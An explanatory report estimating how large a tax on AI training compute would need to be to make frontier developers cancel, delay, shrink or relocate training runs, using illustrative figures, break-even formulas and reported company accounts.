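# How large a training-compute tax must be to change frontier developers' decisions

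## What a training-compute tax is and which decisions it would have to change

A training-compute tax charges companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) for the computing power they use to train their models. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, which opposes the tax, identifies two reasons people support it. Some hope to slow AI down by making computing more expensive, and others want to rebuild the tax system for an economy in which AI does much of the work. A fairly low rate can satisfy those who want revenue, but a slowdown requires a rate high enough to make some very rich and ambitious companies change their plans. That rate depends on which part of the plans is supposed to change.

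### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their models are neural networks, which are vast collections of numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly running data through the network and adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs.

The final training run is the large computation that produces the model a developer will release or use. Before that, researchers use a lot of computing power testing designs at a smaller scale, starting runs that fail, and generating artificial training data with existing models. R&D compute includes all of this and the final run. Inference is separate. It means running the finished model to answer users or do work, and it takes computing power for as long as the model stays in service.

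Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that the final run made up a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof puts the share at about 10%, but notes that the figure rests on one estimate for one lab in one year, plus some evidence from smaller Chinese companies.

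Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A run of that size would take about 530,000 A100s a week at full speed.

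### Why compute is the thing to tax

A developer also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but a tax office would struggle to count any of them. Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy. Chips are physical objects, few companies make the best ones, and a large cluster draws tens of megawatts of electricity. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes compute unusually easy to detect and measure. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate a run's compute beforehand from the model's design and the amount of data. This matters for a tax because the developer would know roughly what it will owe while it can still change its mind.

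Training compute is also attractive as a tax base because it is linked to capability. Models tend to improve fairly predictably as training compute rises, a pattern called scaling laws. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and people rely on them more heavily. But a model's score in training predicts its abilities only loosely, and its abilities predict harm even more loosely, which is why Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They would use it only as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny. An error in the measure matters more for a tax than for a filter, because the developer pays for every extra FLOP whether or not it adds any danger.

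Some of their advice is also out of date. In 2024 they recommended counting only the first big stage of training, since later refinement usually took about 1% as much compute. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports that by early 2026, gains in capability were coming increasingly from that later stage, known as post-training. A tax on only the first stage would now miss a growing part of the work and give developers a reason to move more of it into post-training.

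For some worries, such as job losses, a tax on inference may well be better than one on training compute. For catastrophic misuse or AI systems escaping human control, felipecalerof argues that most of the danger comes from how capable a model is, and less from how much it is used. An inference tax would reduce that danger only indirectly, by cutting the revenue that pays for the next model.

### What the tax falls on and how the law sets the rate

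The tax could apply only to final training runs (a narrow base) or to all R&D compute (a broad base). A narrow base would be easier to police, because a developer can hardly disguise one enormous job but could relabel thousands of scattered experiments as inference. However, it would not tax those experiments, which produce most improvements in algorithms. For unclear cases under a broad base, felipecalerof proposes counting any compute that the company controls and whose outputs benefit its R&D.

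An invented company, the illustrative developer, shows the difference between a narrow and a broad tax. It spends $25 billion a year, of which $10 billion goes on R&D compute, including $1 billion for the final training run, and $15 billion goes on inference, staff and everything else. A narrow tax falls on the $1 billion and a broad one on the $10 billion. The figures are round, but the share spent on R&D compute is close to the share Anthropic spent on training in 2025, which Epoch AI puts at $4.1 billion out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. The largest developers spend more than the illustrative developer. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute alone in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

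The law can set the tax as a percentage of what the compute costs or as a fixed sum per FLOP, whatever the developer paid for it. A 100% rate doubles the price of compute if the supplier's own price stays the same. As compute gets cheaper, the percentage tax on a given training run falls, but the per-FLOP tax does not. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, or 70 cents per 10^18 FLOP. At that price, a 100% tax and a tax of 70 cents per 10^18 FLOP both come to $70 million on a run of that size. The same paper cites a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. After one doubling, the run costs $35 million and the percentage tax is also $35 million, but the per-FLOP tax is still $70 million, or 200% of the cost.

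They also treat experiments differently. Epoch AI notes that a dollar spent on experiments may buy fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Under a broad base, a per-FLOP tax would then take a larger share of spending on the final run than of spending on experiments.

### Correcting a harm and raising money

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three purposes an AI tax can serve: correcting harmful behaviour by putting a price on it, redistributing the costs and gains of AI, and funding the public bodies that oversee the industry. The second and third require revenue, so a tax designed for them works best when developers pay it and otherwise carry on much as before.

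Corrective taxes go back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that markets go wrong when some of an activity's costs fall on outsiders. In one of his examples, a factory owner does not pay for the harm that smoke does to the neighbours, and so produces too much of it. A tax equal to the harm makes the owner bear that cost. Faivre and Cen apply the same reasoning to catastrophic risk from frontier AI, where the developer collects the profits but everyone bears the risk.

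Setting the rate this way requires an estimate of the harm, and estimates for catastrophic risk vary too widely to be useful. A $100 trillion loss has an expected cost of $100 million if its probability is one in a million, and $10 billion if its probability is one in ten thousand. Some economists doubt that the tax should be positive. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht accepts Pigou's rule but suggests that computing may benefit outsiders, for instance when other companies learn from one developer's training. The rule would then call for a subsidy.

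The tax rate needed to deter a training run depends on what the developer stands to gain, so it can't be worked out from the harm alone, even if that harm is measured perfectly. Suppose a run does $2 billion of harm to outsiders and is worth $5 billion to the company after all costs other than the tax. Pigou's rule calls for a tax of $2 billion. The company would still keep $3 billion after paying it, so it would train the model. Much of a developer's gain may be rent, meaning profit above what is needed to keep capital and staff in their present use, and a developer with large rents can pay a large tax without changing its decision.

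A tax on rent, meaning unusually high profits, might be a simpler way to raise revenue. Faivre and Cen think such taxes may also suit the risks of very large models, partly because companies can restructure to stay under a compute threshold. But a tax that takes a fixed share of true rent doesn't change which plan is most profitable, so it does little to discourage training. A compute tax makes a plan less attractive the more compute it uses. Gordon and Patel conclude in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that a tax is unlikely to both raise substantial revenue and slow AI down, because a tax that sharply cuts AI use also shrinks its own base.

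The company that pays a tax does not always bear the cost. A developer might pass the cost on to customers by raising its prices, or to suppliers of chips and data centres by negotiating lower ones. Economists call the final division of the burden the incidence of the tax. Passing on the cost would leave the developer with less reason to change its decisions than the official rate suggests, unless higher prices drove enough customers away.

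### The four decisions

Suppose the tax is introduced while the illustrative developer is preparing its $1 billion run. The company can pay the tax and proceed as planned, or it can reconsider whether, when and where to do the run and how large to make it.

Dropping the run is the most drastic response. The company weighs the whole tax bill against everything it still expects to gain from the model, including keeping customers who would otherwise leave for a rival with a better one. The break-even rate is the tax rate at which going ahead gains the company nothing. Money already spent on experiments doesn't count, because cancelling wouldn't recover it. A tax that arrives late in a project therefore has to be higher to stop the project than one announced before the experiments began.

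A permanent tax at a steady rate does not by itself give a developer a reason to postpone a training run, since it would still owe the tax next year. Waiting is more profitable only if the developer saves more, through cheaper chips or better algorithms, than it loses by going without the model in the meantime. A percentage tax strengthens the case for waiting because the tax falls along with the cost of the run. The delay rate is the tax rate at which waiting becomes more profitable than training now. Expected policy changes can outweigh these considerations. A developer has good reason to wait if it expects the next government to repeal the tax, and good reason to train sooner if it expects a new tax and can finish before it starts.

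The company could also train with less compute and accept a somewhat weaker model. This decision depends on whether the last unit of compute earns more than its price plus the tax, and hardly at all on the run's total profit, so a tax far too low to make the company cancel a run may still lead it to shrink the run. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity, which for small changes is the percentage fall in the compute bought for each 1% rise in its price.

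A company could also move the training run to a country without the tax. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from an American technology think tank, argues that a compute tax would push investment and innovation abroad. The company would compare its tax bill with the cost of finding chips, electricity and data centres elsewhere, and with the trouble that leaving might cause it at home. Training abroad avoids a tax on computing done inside a country, but it would not avoid a tax on every company that sells models there, wherever it trained them. A run that moves no longer appears in the taxing country's records, but it may still produce the same model.

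The four rates can differ widely. Faivre and Cen observe that when companies face threshold decisions, such as whether to relocate, a small change in the tax can produce a large change in behaviour. If moving abroad costs the illustrative developer less than the tax bill at its break-even rate, a rising tax will lead it to move the run abroad before the tax is high enough to make it cancel the run.

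How much the tax slows AI therefore depends on which decisions it changes. Suppose it halves the size of every final training run but doesn't affect growth after that. Training compute has been doubling roughly every six months, according to Heim and Koessler, so the largest runs would be set back once, by about six months. If the tax instead lowered the growth rate, the delay would get longer each year. In either case, if developers kept running experiments as before, better algorithms could offset some of the effect.

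The tax's effect on safety also depends on whose run it stops. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's *Data Taxation*, a hackathon proposal to tax large training runs, points out that the first company to train a new generation of model adds more risk than the companies that follow it. A tax that stops the third-placed developer while the leader pays the tax and trains anyway might do very little for safety.

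### Existing estimates of the rate

No published study appears to estimate the rate at which a compute tax would stop, delay or shrink a frontier training run. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager come closest to a formal treatment in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models competing developers that divide their spending between performance and safety. In this model, when developers are evenly matched, more expensive compute improves safety only if performance grows faster than safety as spending on both rises. In the blog post *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, one of the three, writing as quevivasbien, doubts that changing the price alone is an especially promising way to improve safety and thinks that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work better.

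Sammet and Wale propose a formula that multiplies a model's parameters by the bytes of data used to train it and by a constant. They chose the constant so that the tax on ChatGPT would be $1 billion, about 200 times their figure for the cost of the training run. The tax on a small model for detecting skin cancer would be 73 cents. The formula can therefore keep the tax on small models negligible, but the $1 billion is an assumption, and they do not test whether $100 million would be enough to change developers' decisions.

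Other proposals mention a compute tax without giving a rate. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, mention a tax on each company's FLOP before turning to tradable permits, and felipecalerof recommends a tax that rises with R&D compute, beneath a cap (a legal limit on the quantity of compute). The rates below are therefore calculated from stated assumptions about the illustrative developer, and readers who dispute an assumption can change it and recalculate.

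## Working out how much a given rate adds to a developer's costs

A tax at percentage rate t raises a developer's total costs by s × t, where s is the share of those costs that is taxable. The illustrative developer has costs of $25 billion, so a 100% tax on its $1 billion final run adds $1 billion, or 4%. The same rate on all $10 billion of its R&D compute adds $10 billion, or 40%.

The same calculation can also give the rate needed for a chosen cost increase. Adding 10% to the illustrative developer's costs would take a rate of 25% on the broad base or 250% on the narrow one.

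These calculations assume that the developer buys as much compute as it had planned, its suppliers keep their prices and its customers pay no more than before. The actual tax bill would usually be smaller, because a developer that buys less compute owes less tax. But the calculations are still a quick way to identify rates that are too low to matter much. For example, a 10% tax on the narrow base would cost the illustrative developer $100 million, or 0.4% of its annual spending.

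### How much of a developer's spending is R&D compute

Developers rarely publish this share, so most available figures are estimates. Epoch AI took its figure of $4.1 billion for Anthropic's training in 2025 from reports in The Information. It calculated total expenses of $9.7 billion by adding an expected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion. Anthropic's gross margin was 40%, so Epoch AI treats the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

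Epoch AI calls these estimates "somewhat speculative", but Anthropic's later accounts fit them fairly well. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, in October. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the amended filing, puts compute and infrastructure costs at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's two compute figures add up to $6.8 billion for the whole year, which would leave $2.4 billion for the last quarter. Subtracting the first-half figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) from the nine-month total gives about $2 billion for the third quarter, so $2.4 billion for the fourth is plausible.

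The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts and reported on them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). They list $19.2 billion of research and development costs for 2025, including salaries. OpenAI paid $10.6 billion of this to Microsoft, and Zitron thinks this was most likely the cost of training models. The $10.6 billion excludes whatever OpenAI paid other suppliers for R&D compute.

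| Developer and period | Total costs | R&D compute | Added by a 100% broad tax | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $12.5 billion | about $5 billion | 40% | Zitron; Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $34 billion | probably $10.6 billion or more | 31% or more | Zitron |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 42% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $34.5 billion | less than $18.8 billion | less than 55% | Sacra |
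| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $314 million | $142 million | 45% | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $312 million | $183 million | 59% | Epoch AI |

In the 2026 row for Anthropic, total costs are its revenue of $33.2 billion plus its operating loss of $1.3 billion. The $18.8 billion covers all compute and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, so a broad tax would apply to at most 55% of total costs.

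The true share may well be lower than in 2025. Revenue in those nine months was more than seven times that of all of the previous year, and serving those customers takes compute. If inference cost 30 cents per dollar of revenue, it would have used about $10 billion, leaving $8.8 billion for R&D compute, or 26% of total costs. At 40 cents, R&D compute would be $5.5 billion, or 16%. Both inference costs are assumptions, but they show that a 100% broad tax might now add much less than 40% to the costs of a developer with a large and growing business.

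OpenAI looks more like the illustrative developer. According to *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), it took in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, with operating losses of $9.3 billion and $12.3 billion. Its costs were therefore about $34 billion in six months, as much as in all of 2025. Research and development cost $8.6 billion in the first quarter, or 57% of that quarter's costs. If compute was the same share of R&D spending as the Microsoft payments were in 2025, R&D compute was about 32% of first-quarter costs.

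These figures go out of date quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. If a government estimated tax bills from the previous year's accounts, its estimates would be far too low, even if the shares had barely changed.

For a company with other large businesses, the tax should be compared with the costs of the AI business alone. SpaceX trains models but also launches rockets, and Google has Search and much else, so a broad tax would add a smaller percentage to either company's total costs than to Anthropic's. That doesn't make a training run any cheaper. Capacity rented to another developer should be counted among that developer's costs. Epoch AI notes, for example, that SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

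### Where the 10% figure comes from

For the narrow base, the calculation also requires the share of R&D compute used for final training runs. The illustrative developer's 10% is based mainly on one estimate for OpenAI in 2024.

Epoch AI started with press reports that OpenAI was spending $3 billion on training compute, plus $1 billion on research compute that it was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute, for a total of $5 billion. The reports drew on documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

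Epoch AI then estimated the cost of final runs for models released between spring 2024 and spring 2025 at about $480 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion. Most of this was for one model, GPT-4.5. For that run, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give roughly $400 million. For this model alone, the low ends together give $130 million, or 2.6% of R&D compute spending, and the high ends give $1.2 billion, or 24%. The three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the 10% could easily be off by half. The accounting guess matters less, since using three years instead of two would lower the share to 8%.

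Epoch AI later compared this share with those of two much smaller Chinese developers that had published accounts before going public, and found 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending went on a single video model, whose cost Epoch AI could only estimate as between $5 million and $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12% (range 6% to 24%). Companies behind the frontier may also need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked for others, so their shares might be a poor guide to OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

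The final training run's share of R&D compute also changes from one model to the next. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's projected R&D compute rose over the same period from about $5 billion to about $9 billion a year. If final runs had still cost $480 million, they would have been about 5% of the $9 billion. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* implies a larger share. It projects that a leading company will put about 20% of all its compute into training runs, 20% into synthetic data, 35% into experiments and 5–10% into running AI systems that do research. Training runs would then be roughly a quarter of R&D compute.

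If R&D compute is 40% of a developer's costs and final training runs use 5% to 25% of that compute, a 100% narrow tax adds 2% to 10% to total costs. The legal definition of a final run could also change this figure. Epoch AI counted released models, but a tax on final runs would presumably also cover large models that developers train and keep for their own use.

### Converting a sum per FLOP into a percentage

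A per-FLOP rate becomes a percentage once the price of a FLOP is known. Epoch AI works out the cost of a run with a formula that, for a single FLOP, reduces to:

price per FLOP = price per chip-hour ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second for the 16-bit numbers commonly used in training. At 40% utilisation it performs about 400 trillion a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. A run of 10^27 FLOP then takes about 694 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $1.4 billion, or $1.39 per 10^18 FLOP, so a tax of $1 per 10^18 FLOP adds about 72% to that cost.

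This price is about twice the 70 cents implied by Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, and it varies under other reasonable assumptions. With Epoch AI's range of 15% to 35% utilisation for the main stage of training, and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, compute costs between $1.20 and $5.62 per 10^18 FLOP. The same $1 tax would therefore add between 18% and 83% to the cost of compute.

Newer chips do more computation in an hour and usually rent for more. Suppose one does two and a half times as much as the H100 and rents for $4 an hour. The price of compute falls to $1.11 per 10^18 FLOP, so the $1 tax rises to 90% of the price.

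#### Different kinds of training

Two developers with identical computing bills could owe different sums under a per-FLOP tax. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for its better attempts, leaves chips idle much of the time because the model has to generate the attempts first. At $2 per chip-hour and 5% utilisation, which is within Epoch AI's assumptions for this kind of training, 10^18 FLOP cost about $11, so the $1 tax adds only 9%. A per-FLOP tax would therefore add much less per dollar of computing to the later stages of training, which now produce more of the gains in capability.

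The added cost also depends on the number format used in training. Many chips work faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI uses a peak speed about 53% higher for the chips in its study. If the law counts every operation alike and utilisation stays at 40%, switching to 8-bit training raises the $1 tax from 72% of the cost to about 110%. If the law counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, the tax falls to 55% of the cost, which gives developers a reason to switch.

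The tax could instead count spending or chip-hours, but felipecalerof prefers total FLOP, including failed runs, because the alternatives are easier to game and would affect companies unevenly. Counting FLOP is reasonable for a cap, where the amount of compute is what matters, but a tax per FLOP would add a percentage to costs that varies with the type of work.

Utilisation makes a large difference under a broad base. At $1.39 per 10^18 FLOP, the illustrative developer's $10 billion buys 7.2 × 10^27 FLOP, so the $1 tax comes to $7.2 billion and adds 29% to its costs. If its experiments run at half the utilisation of its final run, the $9 billion it spends on them buys only 3.24 × 10^27 FLOP. Its total tax bill then drops to about $4 billion, which adds 16% to its costs.

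#### What happens as compute gets cheaper

If compute per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the figure Heim and Koessler cite, the $1 tax would rise from 72% of the price of compute to 288% in just over four years. To hold it at 72%, a legislature would have to cut the tax per FLOP by about 28% a year.

The tax also grows as a share of total costs if the developer keeps its computing budget the same and buys more FLOP with it. For the illustrative developer, the $1 tax on a $1 billion final run starts at $720 million, or 2.9% of total costs. Once the same $1 billion buys twice as many FLOP, the tax is $1.44 billion, or 5.8%.

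This may be an advantage for a government that wants to slow AI down, since the effective rate rises without another vote. If a government wants a steady rate, it could link the sum per FLOP to a published price of compute, which would in effect make it a percentage tax.

### Chips that a developer owns

If a developer rents its chips, a percentage tax can be calculated from its invoices. OpenAI owned almost no chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and MiniMax rents everything it uses for R&D. Google trains on chips it designed, in its own data centres, so it has no rental invoice. Its cost has to be imputed by working out what the computing would have cost if Google had paid for it by the hour.

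Leaving out equipment that a developer owns distorts the tax base. Z.ai owns some of its equipment, but its published R&D compute figure covers only what it paid outside suppliers. Epoch AI notes that the true total is therefore higher, and that its 12.3% share for final runs is somewhat too high. If a tax counted only payments to outside suppliers of compute, Z.ai could lower its tax bill by buying more machines.

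One way to impute the cost is to add up what owning the chips costs each year. In an invented example, a chip, with its share of the server, network and building, costs $40,000 and lasts four years. That is $10,000 a year for wear, plus $2,000 for a 10% return on the average $20,000 tied up in it and $2,000 for power and upkeep. If the chip runs 80% of the time, or about 7,000 hours a year, the cost is $2 an hour. If the owner assumes a six-year life, the cost falls to $1.52 an hour and the tax falls by 24%, although the chip has done the same work. Leaving out the return on capital lowers the four-year figure to $1.71.

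The same question arises with leases, which Anthropic has begun using for data-centre capacity that its partners will build and manage. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports rent of $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. A tax on the rent alone would be lighter than a tax on the full cost of the lease, so a developer could choose contracts that reduce its tax.

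The other way is to use a market rent. SpaceX both owns chips and rents them out, and Forlini reports that Anthropic agreed deals for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's compute through 2029. A tax office could use such contracts to estimate what an owner's chips are worth, but they are imperfect evidence because the market is not very open. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it, so a low price for compute might be part of a wider bargain. Urgency also affects prices. Sacra reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic blamed a fall in its profit margin mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. Under a percentage tax, Anthropic would owe more on that compute than on the same amount bought years ahead.

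A per-FLOP tax avoids most of this, since Google would pay the same sum for 10^18 FLOP as a company that rents its compute. That is probably its biggest practical advantage over a percentage rate. Working out how large the tax is relative to Google's compute costs would still require an estimate of those costs, but calculating the bill would not.

When chips are scarce, neither method measures the income a developer gives up by training. If a chip that rents for $2 an hour could have earned $4 an hour from customers, training on it costs the developer $4 an hour in lost income, whether the developer owns the chip or has rented it for the year. A tax of $2 an hour is 100% of the rental price but only 50% of the lost income.

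### Deducting the tax from taxable profits

Companies can usually deduct business costs before paying income tax on their profits. If a compute tax is deductible, it reduces the income tax a profitable developer owes. At the US federal rate of 21%, a developer that pays $1 billion of compute tax saves $210 million of income tax, so its net cost is $790 million, and a 100% compute tax has a net rate of 79%.

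A developer with losses gets nothing back at first. It can generally carry the loss forward to offset later profits, but money saved later is worth less. If it waits five years and discounts future money at 10% a year, the $210 million is worth about $130 million today and the net rate is 87%. If it never makes a profit, it pays the full 100%.

OpenAI is clearly in the second group for now, with an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025. Anthropic is close to the line between the two groups. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Parekh 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*) and then, by Sacra's figures, a loss of $567 million in the third. Profits in published accounts are only a rough guide to taxable profits, but a deductible compute tax would still cost Google less per dollar of tax than OpenAI, which could make it harder for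 newer companies to catch up.

Deducting the tax does not change the percentage it adds to a developer's costs if the other costs are deductible too. On the broad base, a 100% tax costs the illustrative developer $10 billion, or $7.9 billion if it is profitable and can deduct the tax. Deducting its other costs reduces them from $25 billion to $19.75 billion, so the tax adds 40% either way. Comparing the $7.9 billion with the full $25 billion would count the deduction for the tax but not for the other costs, and so understate the increase.

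The tax and a run's earnings should also be compared on the same basis, either both before income tax or both after it. Suppose a run earns $5 billion after all costs except the compute tax. Income tax at 21% would leave the developer $3.95 billion. A deductible compute tax of $5 billion would also cost it $3.95 billion after the deduction, so the developer would gain nothing by going ahead, just as it would without an income tax.

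The law can also forbid the deduction, as US law does for the tax on share buybacks. A compute tax of $3.95 billion would then be enough to wipe out the gain from the same run.

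## Finding the rate at which a training run no longer pays

A developer will go ahead with a training run if the run is worth more than its compute and the tax cost together. Call the worth of the run V and the cost of its compute C. At a percentage rate t the tax comes to t × C, so the run pays as long as:

V > C + t × C

The break-even rate is the t that makes the two sides equal:

t = V ÷ C − 1

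V is the extra profit the developer expects from doing the run, before paying for the compute. It excludes profit the developer would have earned anyway, for example from customers content with the old model. Any other costs the developer could still avoid by cancelling are subtracted. V is an average over good and bad outcomes, so a run with an 80% chance of adding $25 billion and a 20% chance of adding nothing has a V of $20 billion.

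Suppose the illustrative developer expects its $1 billion final run to add $20 billion in value. On the narrow base, the break-even rate is 20 ÷ 1 − 1 = 19, or 1,900%. On the broad base, the company has to decide whether its whole R&D programme is worth running. If the programme uses $10 billion of compute and is worth $30 billion after staff and other non-compute costs, the break-even rate is 30 ÷ 10 − 1 = 2, or 200%.

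The break-even rate is 1,900% on the narrow base and 200% on the broad one, but the tax bills are almost the same, at $19 billion and $20 billion. At break-even, the tax takes the developer's whole net gain on either base. Because 1,900% sounds far more extreme than 200%, it helps to convert any proposed rate into dollars before judging it. At the earlier price of $1.39 per 10^18 FLOP, these rates would be about $26 and $2.80 per 10^18 FLOP.

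### How far the rate moves with expected profits

All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Expected profits | Final run is worth | Narrow break-even rate | R&D programme is worth | Broad break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $5 billion | 400% | $12 billion | 20% |
| Middle | $20 billion | 1,900% | $30 billion | 200% |
| High | $60 billion | 5,900% | $100 billion | 900% |

Expected profit (V) matters most. The cost of compute (C) has just as much influence on the rate, since halving C does the same as doubling V, but outsiders can usually estimate C to within a factor of about two. An error in V also changes both the rate and the tax bill that would stop the run, whereas an error in C has little effect on the bill. If the final run costs $2 billion rather than $1 billion, the narrow rate drops from 1,900% to 900%, but the tax that would stop the run only drops from $19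 billion to $18 billion.

V depends on guesses about how much the model adds to sales, how long those sales last and the profit margin on them. The $20 billion could come from $25 billion a year of extra sales for two years, with 40% left after paying to serve those customers. If a rival's model overtakes this one after one year, V is $10 billion and the narrow rate is 900%. If the margin is 30% instead of 40%, the rate is 1,400%. With both changes, it is 650%.

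Small chances of enormous profits matter even more. A developer that believes a run has a 1% chance of earning an additional $5 trillion should add $50 billion to V, which raises the narrow rate by 5,000 percentage points. Nobody outside the company can check whether the probability is 1% or 0.01%, and people inside it may well disagree.

On the broad base, the break-even rate is most sensitive to the programme's estimated value in the low case. Raising that value from $12 billion to $15 billion, a change well within any estimate's margin of error, raises the break-even rate from 20% to 50%.

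### What the developer has already paid for

The decision to cancel depends only on costs the developer can still avoid. Suppose $5 billion of the illustrative developer's experiments serve only the new model, which also requires $2 billion of staff time and other spending. The remaining $4 billion of experiments improve existing products or contribute to later models, so they go ahead either way. The tax rate that would stop the $20 billion model depends on when the developer learns of the tax.

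| When the developer learns of the tax | Compute still to buy | Other costs still to pay | Narrow break-even rate | Broad break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before work on the model starts | $6 billion | $2 billion | 1,200% | 200% |
| Halfway through the experiments | $3.5 billion | $1 billion | 1,550% | 443% |
| Just before the final run | $1 billion | none | 1,900% | 1,900% |

We find the narrow rate by subtracting every remaining cost from $20 billion and dividing the result by the $1 billion cost of the run. We find the broad rate by subtracting the remaining non-compute costs from $20 billion, dividing the result by the remaining compute cost, and then subtracting 1. The calculation assumes that a broad tax doesn't apply to experiments the developer has already done.

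Timing makes a much bigger difference under a broad tax. A 200% broad tax announced a year or two ahead could stop this model before work on it starts. If the same tax arrived just before the final run, it would cost the developer $2 billion on a run worth $20 billion. Developers would therefore go ahead with most of the first generation of models after a surprise tax, and any effect would come with the next generation.

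#### Compute under long contracts

Developers increasingly contract for computing capacity years before they use it. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of such contracts in Anthropic's October prospectus and reports that the company can't cancel 70% of them by value. If Anthropic dropped a training run, it would still owe suppliers under those contracts.

The cost that counts is then whatever the chips could have earned in some other use. Call that O, and the formula becomes:

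t = (V − O) ÷ C

If the illustrative developer's $10 billion of compute would otherwise sit idle, O is zero and the broad break-even rate rises from 200% to 300%. If customers would have paid $20 billion for it, the rate falls to 100%. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was so short of capacity that it paid extra for short-term compute, so its chips would hardly have sat idle. Such a shortage makes training easier to deter, but Anthropic has also signed for a great deal of capacity, and a glut of long-term capacity would make training harder to deter.

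### What reported figures suggest about expected profits

Developers don't publish what they expect to earn from a particular run, so outsiders have to estimate it from accounts, share prices and contracts, each of which distorts the estimate differently.

#### Past models

Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimated that OpenAI kept about 30% of the revenue from GPT-5 after paying for the compute to run it. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin*, a summary of the study, the model's four months in service were too short to recoup its research and development costs.

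This calculation probably understates V for a company that plans to keep going, because it covers only a single model's accounts. It leaves out the customers who stayed for the next model and the research that went into that model. As a result, it puts the broad break-even rate below zero, which implausibly implies that OpenAI should not have developed GPT-5 even without a tax.

*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the companies' losses to the rapid growth of compute. With a gross margin of 50%, the compute that serves customers earns twice its cost, which is enough to pay for itself and an equal amount of R&D compute. But if a company's compute triples every year, half of next year's compute is 1.5 times all it has now, so the company needs outside money to do R&D this year on the scale of next year's inference. On this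 view, it makes more sense to compare one year's R&D with the following year's sales.

The argument implies that a company that has stopped growing would earn only enough gross profit to pay for its R&D compute, leaving nothing for staff, let alone a tax. A broad tax at almost any rate would then force it to cut back, unless it could raise prices.

#### Revenue and margins

The year-on-year comparison gives very different break-even tax rates for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's R&D compute cost about $4.1 billion in 2025, and its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. If serving customers cost 30 to 40 cents per dollar of revenue, $20–23 billion was left, about five times the cost of the R&D compute. On that basis, 2025's R&D would have broken even at a tax of roughly 390% to 470%.

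But Anthropic also had $15.7 billion of costs other than compute in those nine months. If all of them were necessary to earn the revenue, only $4–8 billion was left, and the break-even rate was between 4% and 85%. Probably only some of those costs were necessary, because part of the money went to staff working on future models. Part of the revenue also came from models that Anthropic trained in 2026, and it would have had some sales even if it had done no R&D in 2025.

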